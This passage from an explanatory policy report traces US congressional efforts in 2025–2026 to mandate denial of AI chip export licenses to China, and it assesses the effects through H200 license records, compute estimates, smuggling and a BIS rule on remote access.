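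| AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate bill (S. 4456) | Introduced and sent to the Senate Banking Committee | April 30, 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, amendment to the House defense bill | Proposed, but the House passed the defense bill without it | June and July 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, amendment to the Senate defense bill | Proposed, but the Senate never voted on it | July 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, final defense bill | Leaders and committee chairs agreed to include it | December 3, 2026 |

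### How the GAIN AI Act failed in 2025

A year earlier, a milder bill, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate but failed in negotiations over the defense bill. It would have required chip companies to fill orders from American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Its sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, now leads the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate.

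Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the GAIN AI Act in his manager's amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill. A manager's amendment is a large package of changes that the senator in charge of a bill assembles for the Senate to adopt together. In September 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans to remove the act. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration worried the act would undermine a strategy of flooding global markets and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China.

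The Senate easily passed the measure anyway on October 9, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) reported. The House had already passed its own defense bill in early September, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

White House officials focused on the negotiations between the two chambers. In November they called key lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and told them to oppose the bill, Axios's sources said. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) described the same campaign a day later. Nvidia also opposed the bill, but Amazon and Microsoft, two of its largest customers, had welcomed changes to it. By then the bill exempted certain "trusted" companies from some export licensing.

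Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and members of Congress on December 3, 2025, and the measure was out of the defense bill by the end of the day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* reported that the House had rejected it, but more likely the negotiators left it out of the final text and the House never voted on it separately. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* treated the outcome as a win for Nvidia over some of its biggest customers. Trump signed the bill on December 18, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

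In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks's office said that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales included the "core principles" of the GAIN AI Act. The office was presumably referring to the exporter's certification that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order.

### The SAFE Chips and RESTRICT Acts stayed in committee

Senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act on December 4, 2025, the day after the GAIN AI Act failed. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, which handles export controls. As of June 2026, its congressional record listed only the introduction and the referral. The bill appears to have had no hearing or markup (the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it). The committee held a hearing on export controls on December 3, 2026, but it was about Nvidia's conduct and the government's enforcement.

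The timing probably hurt the bill. Trump approved H200 sales four days later, and after that, a Republican chairman who scheduled a vote on the bill would have been asking his members to overrule the president.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the RESTRICT Act. The committee's Republican majority decides which bills it takes up. When the committee voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, Roll Call noted that Republicans hadn't scheduled a markup of Meeks's bill, and there is no sign that they did so later.

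### The House committee vote in January 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. Two Republicans, Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, voted against it, and neither explained his vote at the meeting. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted "present." He said the bill was starting to turn Congress into a regulator and that Congress is not good at regulating.

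The vote was lopsided even though Sacks had come out against the bill the week before. He shared an X post arguing that the bill would handicap Trump in dealing with China, and commented "Correct." The bill's sponsor was the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, and fifteen other Republicans had signed on, but the post alleged that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff members were behind it. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but that he himself advised against it.

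The administration wasn't united, though. Mast said he had based his revised text partly on "technical assistance" from the administration, which usually means an agency commented on the drafting without taking a position on the bill. The revision added the upper tier of chips that Commerce could not license. Meeks said this would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China for at least two years. He would have preferred a direct ban on the H200 as well, but he voted for the bill.

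Republicans on the committee were willing to limit Trump's powers but not to criticize his decision to allow H200 sales to China. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that these sales endangered national security. The statement would have had no legal effect, and the committee rejected it along party lines.

Committee approval allowed House leaders to schedule a vote of the full House. They don't appear to have done so.

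### Which SAFE Chips sponsors moved to the AI OVERWATCH Act?

Senator Jim Banks introduced the Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30, 2026. His *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists six original sponsors. Five of them (Banks, Warren, Ricketts, Cotton and Shaheen) were already sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act, and the sixth, Nevada Democrat Catherine Cortez Masto, was not. The other five SAFE Chips sponsors (Chris Coons, Dave McCormick, Andy Kim, Tim Kaine and Dan Sullivan) weren't original sponsors of the new bill.

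Ricketts and the other senators shifted their effort to the AI OVERWATCH Act, though senators can sponsor both bills. The act is weaker than the other bill because it would eventually let the Commerce Department license the H200, but nearly every Republican on a House committee had already voted for it.

The Senate sent S. 4456 to the Banking Committee too. Its sponsors then tried to pass it through the defense bill, the approach Banks had tried in 2025.

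### Two defense bills in July 2026

In June, Mast proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act as an amendment to the House defense bill. The House passed the defense bill on July 22 without it or anything comparable, according to Kasanmascheff. The Rules Committee, which the majority's leaders control, decides which amendments the House may vote on, and it probably didn't allow a vote on this one.

The House passed the $1.15 trillion defense bill, but accounts differ on the count. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, and Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, give it as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk has 219 to 206. The vote was close because nearly all Democrats opposed the bill over the war in Iran, not over chips.

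In the Senate, Wicker agreed to put three chip measures in that year's manager's amendment. Besides the AI OVERWATCH Act, they were:

- the Chip Security Act, which would require ways of tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad
- the MATCH Act, which would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China certain chipmaking equipment

The three measures were in a manager's amendment to the Senate defense bill, but such an amendment is only a proposal until the Senate adopts it, and the Senate never did. Banks announced on July 14 that he had "secured" his bill's inclusion in the defense bill. The same day, a motion to begin debate on the defense bill won 50 votes to 46, ten short of the 60 it needed. Democrats blocked the motion over Iran and the bill's cost. Later news reports still said that the Senate version "already includes" the three measures.

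The Senate still hadn't taken up the bill in the fall. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. Kasanmascheff reported that the chip measures were still in a proposed amendment on November 23.

The AI OVERWATCH Act went into the final negotiations in a weaker formal position than the GAIN AI Act had a year earlier. It had the support of senior senators in both parties, but neither chamber had voted for it, whereas the full Senate had voted for the GAIN AI Act.

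### Lobbying before the election

Conservative groups tried to prevent a repeat of 2025. On August 27, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and to Scalise, asking them to pass all three measures (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). The White House had called Scalise, among others, about the GAIN AI Act, and the groups may have hoped to persuade him to respond differently this time.

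A week later, on September 3, an industry coalition sent its own letter asking congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led the coalition. The groups argued that location tracking would reinforce a perception abroad that American products "cannot be trusted." They also opposed the MATCH Act, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Anthropic was an exception among the major AI companies.

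Senate Democrats pressed for a vote later that month, while the Chinese leader Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit. Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away export controls. Warren said that Congress should set the policy by law and that Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table." A White House spokesman answered that the administration had the most rigorous export controls in modern history, but did not say whether Trump supported the bills.

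Nvidia and AMD meanwhile asked the administration to press Congress, as it had in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Politico story, they wanted lawmakers to drop the AI OVERWATCH language from the defense bill and change the Chip Security Act. The companies were reportedly seeking changes rather than a broader rollback of controls on China, so they might have settled for softer wording. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had sat at Trump's table at the state dinner for Xi the week before.

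### Why the bills' chances improved in November

#### The election

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new members take office on January 3, 2027, so the outgoing Republican Congress was still writing the defense bill. But opponents of the chip measures had less to gain from delay, because the next Congress was likely to be at least as strict.

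The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* pointed out that Republican leaders also had a reason to act while they still controlled the wording. The heavy defeat made some Republicans more willing to break with Trump. They first did so openly on China policy, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce*.

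Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become House speaker in January, said on November 9 that Democrats would work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill. In a joint statement the same day, Banks and Warren called for their bill to be included in the final bill.

#### The scandal at Nvidia

On October 29, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed on suspicion of smuggling some of them to China. On November 8, Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her but said he had never believed she was a spy. China denies that she is one.

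He resigned on November 12, and the board brought him back on November 23 after Trump and Vice President JD Vance lobbied the directors. The same day, Schumer cited that decision as a reason for Congress to act on chip exports.

The affair mattered to the bills, though it had little to do with licensing policy, because Huang had been the most effective lobbyist against them and much of his influence came from his direct access to Trump. US officials quoted by Mint said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been planning tighter controls in 2025, and believed Trump agreed with them, until Huang called him and recommended the H200 sales. After November 2026, siding with Huang was much harder for a member of Congress to justify.

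#### The license records

On November 7 the Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or build servers with them, including some with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. On November 19 Mast released the department's records of the chips it had approved for Chinese buyers. Two of the largest buyers, Tencent and Alibaba, are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

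A Commerce Department spokesperson said the agencies had produced "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions" that protected national security, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Nvidia had said before the records came out that the Chinese military hadn't bought its chips.

The records strengthened the case for giving Congress a say over individual licenses, because lawmakers learned of these approvals only months after Commerce granted them. They do less to support the ban on Blackwell-class chips, since Commerce hadn't been licensing those. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, Commerce might still be able to issue H200 licenses like the ones that caused the outcry.

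#### The White House

The administration had taken no public position on the three measures by mid-July. On November 9, Mast disclosed that the AI OVERWATCH Act's new provisions on overseas data centers had come from the White House. Officials also gave technical comments on the MATCH Act. The Korea Times described this as engagement short of an endorsement, but it was a big change from 2025, when the White House spent November trying to get the GAIN AI Act removed.

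European governments, worried about the Dutch equipment maker ASML, asked the administration for help against the MATCH Act and got little. A senior European official told Politico that the Americans had replied, in effect, that the bill was Congress's idea and they hadn't wanted it, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*.

By the end of the month Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable.

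### The first week of December

House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1, and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, the next day. Meeks said Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but maintained that the company had followed the law.

On December 3, exactly a year after the GAIN AI Act failed, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three measures to the final defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Scott's consent mattered because his committee handles the subject and had never sent the SAFE Chips Act or, apparently, S. 4456 to the full Senate. Eastland learned of the approval from people familiar with the talks, and no public document yet confirms it.

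Scott then opened a televised hearing with Huang as the witness. "We are here today because our national security was jeopardized," Scott said in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told Scott he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Banks brought up the GAIN AI Act again at the hearing after Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies, which was roughly what the bill would have required. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the bill, and that Huang had called it "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he didn't remember the remark and didn't know the bill's details. Eastland noted that Huang had made the remark to reporters at the Capitol a year earlier.

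Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

The White House has since signaled that it will support some of the measures that Banks and others want in the defense bill, Mint reported, though the report did not make clear which ones. Trump has sounded less eager. He told reporters on December 4 that "at some point, we are going to have to get back to making chips." The administration usually asks for its last changes while negotiators are combining the House and Senate bills, and Eastland reported that the chip measures had come through that stage nearly intact.

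### What still has to happen

Leaders have to publish the final text, both chambers have to pass it, and Trump has to sign it or let it become law. Thune took the first procedural step on December 3 by filing to end debate on a shell bill, whose contents the Senate will replace with text that would include temporary government funding and possibly the defense bill and a farm bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that Thune wanted the text out that weekend because government funding runs out on Friday, December 11.

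Iran is again the main obstacle. Republicans need some Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats want the package to cut off money for offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorizes them. Some of the strongest supporters of chip controls are making this demand. Kaine co-wrote the Iran proposal, and Coons, the lead Democrat on the SAFE Chips Act, said it was "very broadly popular" with his colleagues, according to WSOC-TV's *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump’s war in Iran*. Trump would have to accept any deal, and he has shown little willingness to end the blockade of Iranian ports.

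In one of the smaller disputes, Warren and eleven other senators want negotiators to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. She could vote against a package that contains her own chip bill.

If Congress combines the defense bill with government funding, Trump could block the chip measures only by vetoing both. He vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him on New Year's Day 2021. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, and an unsigned bill dies if Congress adjourns for good before then. If the talks drag on and the defense bill reaches Trump after December 22, it could therefore fail without a veto for Congress to override. Trump will host Xi at the G-20 summit in Miami this month.

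The SAFE Chips Act, the RESTRICT Act and both stand-alone versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act will lapse if they haven't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors could reintroduce them the same week, but the bills would get new numbers and start over in committee.

Democrats would then run the committees and could probably get a chip bill to a vote. But Trump could veto a separate bill much more easily than one included in the defense bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

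## What would a mandatory denial change in practice?

A ban on H200 licenses would stop few shipments if it took effect today. Nvidia stopped sending the chips to China in November 2026, and the Chinese government had already kept most of them out. The ban would matter more if Nvidia resumed shipments or the Chinese government let more chips in. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved chips with roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

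A ban on Blackwell licenses would change nothing at first, because the Commerce Department hasn't been granting them, but it would stop this administration or the next from starting to do so.

### How many chips have reached China?

The licensing records that Mast released in November run from December 2025 to May 11, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China in that time, and Commerce approved 879,000, about a quarter. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent.

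None of the chips had shipped by May 11. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If "several" means five, that is 50,000 chips, or about 6 percent of what Commerce had approved.

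On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products, such as the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products there in the previous quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. By Kress's account, those sales have stopped, though Eastland attributed the same $2.4 billion to "less-advanced chips," which could suggest that they will continue.

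The $2.4 billion in revenue seems too low for a stockpile of 600,000 chips, since it comes to only $4,000 per chip. CNA's figures imply that a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market in late 2025, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. Nvidia probably hadn't counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales in that quarter, unless the sources overstated how many there were.

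Nvidia hasn't explained why it halted H200 shipments to China or said whether the halt is permanent, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes. AMD has said only that it complies with export law. A mandatory denial would therefore make Nvidia's voluntary halt a legal requirement and extend it to AMD.

Nvidia's remaining business in China is in weaker chips. A mandatory denial probably wouldn't apply to its new RTX PRO 5500 card if the card counts as a workstation product, even though the buyers mainly want it for running AI models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. One source said buyers might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they ordered. For these three companies,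 that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Deliveries should start in early 2027.

#### The stockpile in Hong Kong

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are the largest group of chips that a new law could affect immediately. They presumably left the United States under valid licenses. Of the three bills, only the AI OVERWATCH Act would cancel existing licenses, and that clause may have been dropped from the version for the defense bill. Without it, Beijing would still decide whether the chips went beyond Hong Kong.

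If the clause took effect while the chips still belonged to a distributor, passing them on to Tencent or Alibaba would probably require a new license, which Commerce would have to refuse until the initial pause ended. If the Chinese companies had already taken ownership in Hong Kong, the clause might come too late.

### How much computing power is at stake?

Researchers usually add up different chips in H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method, which divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The H200 counts as one because it has the same processor as the H100 with better memory. The MI325X counts as 1.32.

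The 879,000 approved chips come to 879,000 H100 equivalents if they were all H200s, or 1.16 million if they were all MI325Xs. The true figure is in between, probably near the lower end if most were Nvidia's H200s.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The group estimated each manufacturer's sales and divided the chips among owners, using company accounts, analysts' research and data on large data centers. It put Google's share at about 5 million H100 equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide and just over 1 million in Chinese hands.

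The Chinese figure includes chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, but excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates separately. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100 equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

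| Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Approved for China by May 11, 2026 | 0.88 million to 1.16 million |
| Requested for China in the same period | 3.4 million to 4.5 million |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 0.6 million |
| Owned in China at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | just over 1 million |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 0.29 million to 1.6 million |

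If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have roughly doubled China's legal stock. They would have increased the total stock, including Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, by about half.

These totals are rough. ChinaTalk also published an estimate based on demand, which calculates how many chips it would take to supply the computing that Chinese AI services use. The result depends on the share of China's chips running at any moment, which the author put at 10 to 30 percent. Changing that share by one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100 equivalents, a fifth of what Commerce approved.

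Huawei could not quickly make up the difference. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that China would make 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, based on China's capacity to produce processor dies and high-bandwidth memory. By its specifications, the H200 is about 32 percent faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's best chip when the study came out. Matching 879,000 H200s would take about 1.16 million Ascend 910Cs, and more in practice because Huawei's software is less reliable.

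### What would the sales do to the American lead?

The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The range depends on how one counts 4-bit calculation, which Blackwell chips support but Hopper chips don't. AI companies had barely begun to use it when the study came out.

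With unlimited H200 sales, the American advantage fell to between 1.3 and 4 times if AI companies kept to 8-bit numbers. It fell to between 2.1 and 6.7 times if they made full use of 4-bit ones. (The paper's summary puts the bottom of the range at 1.2.)

Part of that drop comes from smuggling rather than legal sales. The baseline includes no smuggling, but the H200 scenarios also include some Blackwells smuggled into China. A fairer baseline would include the smuggling that would happen anyway, so it would start with a smaller American advantage.

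The Institute for Progress's earlier study of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, had similar results. The researchers estimated that selling the B30A to China would reduce a 31-fold American advantage to less than fourfold. In their most aggressive scenario, in which other American companies also sold similar chips, China would have a 1.1-fold advantage.

The gap between the two chips is smaller than their generations suggest. The institute calculated that a Chinese lab would pay about 50 percent more to match an American training cluster if it used H200s, and about 20 percent more if it used B30As. With either chip, the lab could make up for slower speeds by buying more chips, and government subsidies could cover some of the cost.

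The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the number of chips sold matters more than the decision to sell them, because a few hundred thousand H200-class chips would be very different from several million. The Institute for Progress had forecast that China would buy more than 2 million in a year without restrictions. Companies then applied for 3.4 million in about five months, though they may have asked for more than they expected to get. The Commerce Department approved less than half the forecast number, and a small fraction of the approved chips reached the mainland.

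The worst outcomes described in these studies didn't happen in 2026, but American policy was only part of the reason. The institute had expected Chinese companies to remain eager to buy the H200, and they were. It also pointed out that Beijing had placed no restrictions on the chip, but Beijing soon did.

The H200 is also getting older. The Institute for Progress noted that AI companies had used earlier chip generations to train leading models for about four years, and expected Hopper chips, which include the H200, to stay useful for this throughout 2026. A denial that began in 2027 would withhold a chip past its peak usefulness. Chinese buyers still want it, though. CNA reported that the unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, to about $900,000.

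### Does denial speed up China's own chip industry?

Opponents of the controls argue that a ban helps Huawei. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on developing better chips, and their engineers get used to its software. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research group, goes further and argues that the ban suited Beijing, which would rather Chinese companies bought Chinese chips, even worse ones. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) points out that China barred its companies from buying Nvidia products in September 2025, a month after Washington allowed H20 sales.

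In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by advertised speed. Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's exports after the H20 restrictions. Jensen Huang has said the controls took Nvidia from a near monopoly of China's data center market to effectively nothing.

Huawei can gain market share without making more chips. If it already sells everything it can produce, a ban on Nvidia's chips leaves Chinese companies with fewer chips in total and Huawei with a larger share of them. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, export controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive, and unstable, poorly documented software hinders wider use of Chinese chips. A ban on Nvidia's chips would not make large-scale production less expensive, but it might lead to better software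 over time as more engineers work on the problems.

Chinese companies' purchases suggest that domestic chip supply falls well short of demand. They have ordered more than 6 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, which are much weaker than the H200, and would be unlikely to want so many if Huawei could meet their needs. Huawei has also struggled to win over even willing customers for AI training. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Senate's new SAFE bill is set to curb access*, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, tried Chinese chips, found their performance too poor, and went back to Nvidia.

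Beijing's actions since 2025 fit ITIF's account of what China wants, but they weaken the argument that selling chips would slow Huawei down. The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* reported that in September 2025 regulators told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. In July 2026 officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favor Chinese chips for running models. The government was protecting Huawei's market while American chips were available, so Huawei didn't need an American ban to keep its customers.

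Several years of steady sales might lead Beijing to trust the supply of U.S. chips and relax its self-reliance policy. On this view, the policy is partly a response to earlier bans. Washington cut off the H800 and then the H20, which gave Beijing good reason to limit its dependence on the H200. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that Chinese policy already calls for self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as Chinese ones catch up. Chinese commentators are divided, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes one camp that wants to buy the best foreign chips so that the country's AI companies don't fall behind.

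Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of chip denials from that of other US and Chinese policies. Since 2022 the United States has restricted both chips and chipmaking equipment, while China has subsidized its manufacturers and steered customers to them. The chip controls increase demand for Huawei's products, but the equipment controls make those products harder to supply. SemiAnalysis forecast that production of Huawei's AI dies would rise 2.75 times during 2026, but no one can tell how much it would have grown if Nvidia had been selling freely.

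For a denial of 18 to 30 months, the manufacturing limits probably matter more than the extra demand. Huawei doesn't plan to produce a chip as good as the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, and it would then have to mass-produce it. A longer ban would give Huawei more time to use its captive customers to improve its products.

### Smuggled chips

A ban on licenses has no direct effect on smugglers, who don't apply for them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist combined public evidence with a probability model to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. CNAS, a Washington research organization, published their work in 2025.

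China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to trade records cited in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Undeclared Nvidia servers could explain the gap, though the records don't show what the shipments contained. Purchase records capture much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in contracts with Chinese universities and research institutes, worth $1.7 million.

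A mandatory denial might increase smuggling by leaving buyers with no legal alternative. The Institute for Progress assumed in its study of H200 sales that China would not need to smuggle Blackwells if it could buy the B30A legally. Prices are already high enough to make smuggling worth the risk. CNA reported offers of more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a Blackwell server in mainland China. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also push prices up.

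Other measures deal with smuggling more directly. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on November 23, as Lau and colleagues reported. A week later, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track the location of its chips. The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking or inventory monitoring by law.

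### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting may give Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling does, but nobody has published a reliable figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents, starting from the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud providers own and allowing for what American AI labs rent. The upper figure is a ceiling on what Chinese companies could be renting, and is about nine times what they own. Even the lower figure is about three quarters of what Commerce approved for sale.

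As introduced, the three bills do little about chip rentals. Their headquarters clauses cover chips shipped to Chinese companies abroad, but it is unclear whether they cover chips that another company owns and rents to them. Commerce already requires a license for those shipments and restated the requirement in guidance at the end of May 2026, according to Tolomia (2026), *The U.S. is closing a loophole*.

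#### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS addressed the rental gap in a rule that took effect on November 19. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A supplier that is aware of a high probability that this is the case counts as knowing it.

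The limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. That equals 758 H200s or 334 B200s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Training the largest AI models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, so the limit is far below what a leading Chinese lab would want.

Data centers also have duties under the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how these work:

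- A data center that starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies needs BIS's approval, even if its chips arrived before the rule.
- Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get a license, which gives them until February 17, 2027.
- A supplier has to ask how the data center checks its customers. If the center won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the Chinese customers unless it can resolve the doubt.
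- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the required monthly reports go to BIS.

The license requirement also applies when a data center trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

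The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were running at less than $10 billion a year when it stopped them. If Jefferies is roughly right, overseas data centers with Chinese customers were a much larger market for Nvidia than licensed sales to China. Kress said the rule wouldn't reduce total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

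#### What the rule leaves open

BIS will review applications case by case, so it could approve large rentals to Chinese companies. A mandatory denial that covered only shipments of chips wouldn't prevent those approvals. If the provider files a notice, the rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products people see. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would clearly benefit.

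Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, because those chips are not exported. They could also spread their work over many data centers and stay under the limit at each one. The rule adds together centers that share computing resources, so this would be difficult when training a large model. It would be easier when running finished models, since separate centers can answer separate users. But to rent as much computing power as 879,000 H200s provide, the companies would need more than 1,100 unconnected data centers.

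That calculation assumes the limit applies to all of a center's Chinese customers together. The two National Law Review articles word this differently, one referring to "companies" and the other to "a company." If each customer has its own limit, one large center could serve dozens of Chinese companies without a license.

The legal basis for restricting rentals of computing power is the most serious weakness. BIS used to advise that these rentals were not subject to its export rules, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. It now says a 2023 rule already restricted some of them. BIS had also pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that would give it authority over rentals, apparently because it thought it needed that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes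 the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority under the Export Control Reform Act.

A data center company that lost Chinese customers could argue in court that Commerce lacks the authority to restrict remote access to chips. Congress could settle the question by granting that authority explicitly. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in the final negotiations includes provisions on remote access, but if they only restrict new shipments to data centers that serve Chinese customers, Commerce's power over chips already there would remain in doubt.

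## Should Congress fix the denial, and for how long?

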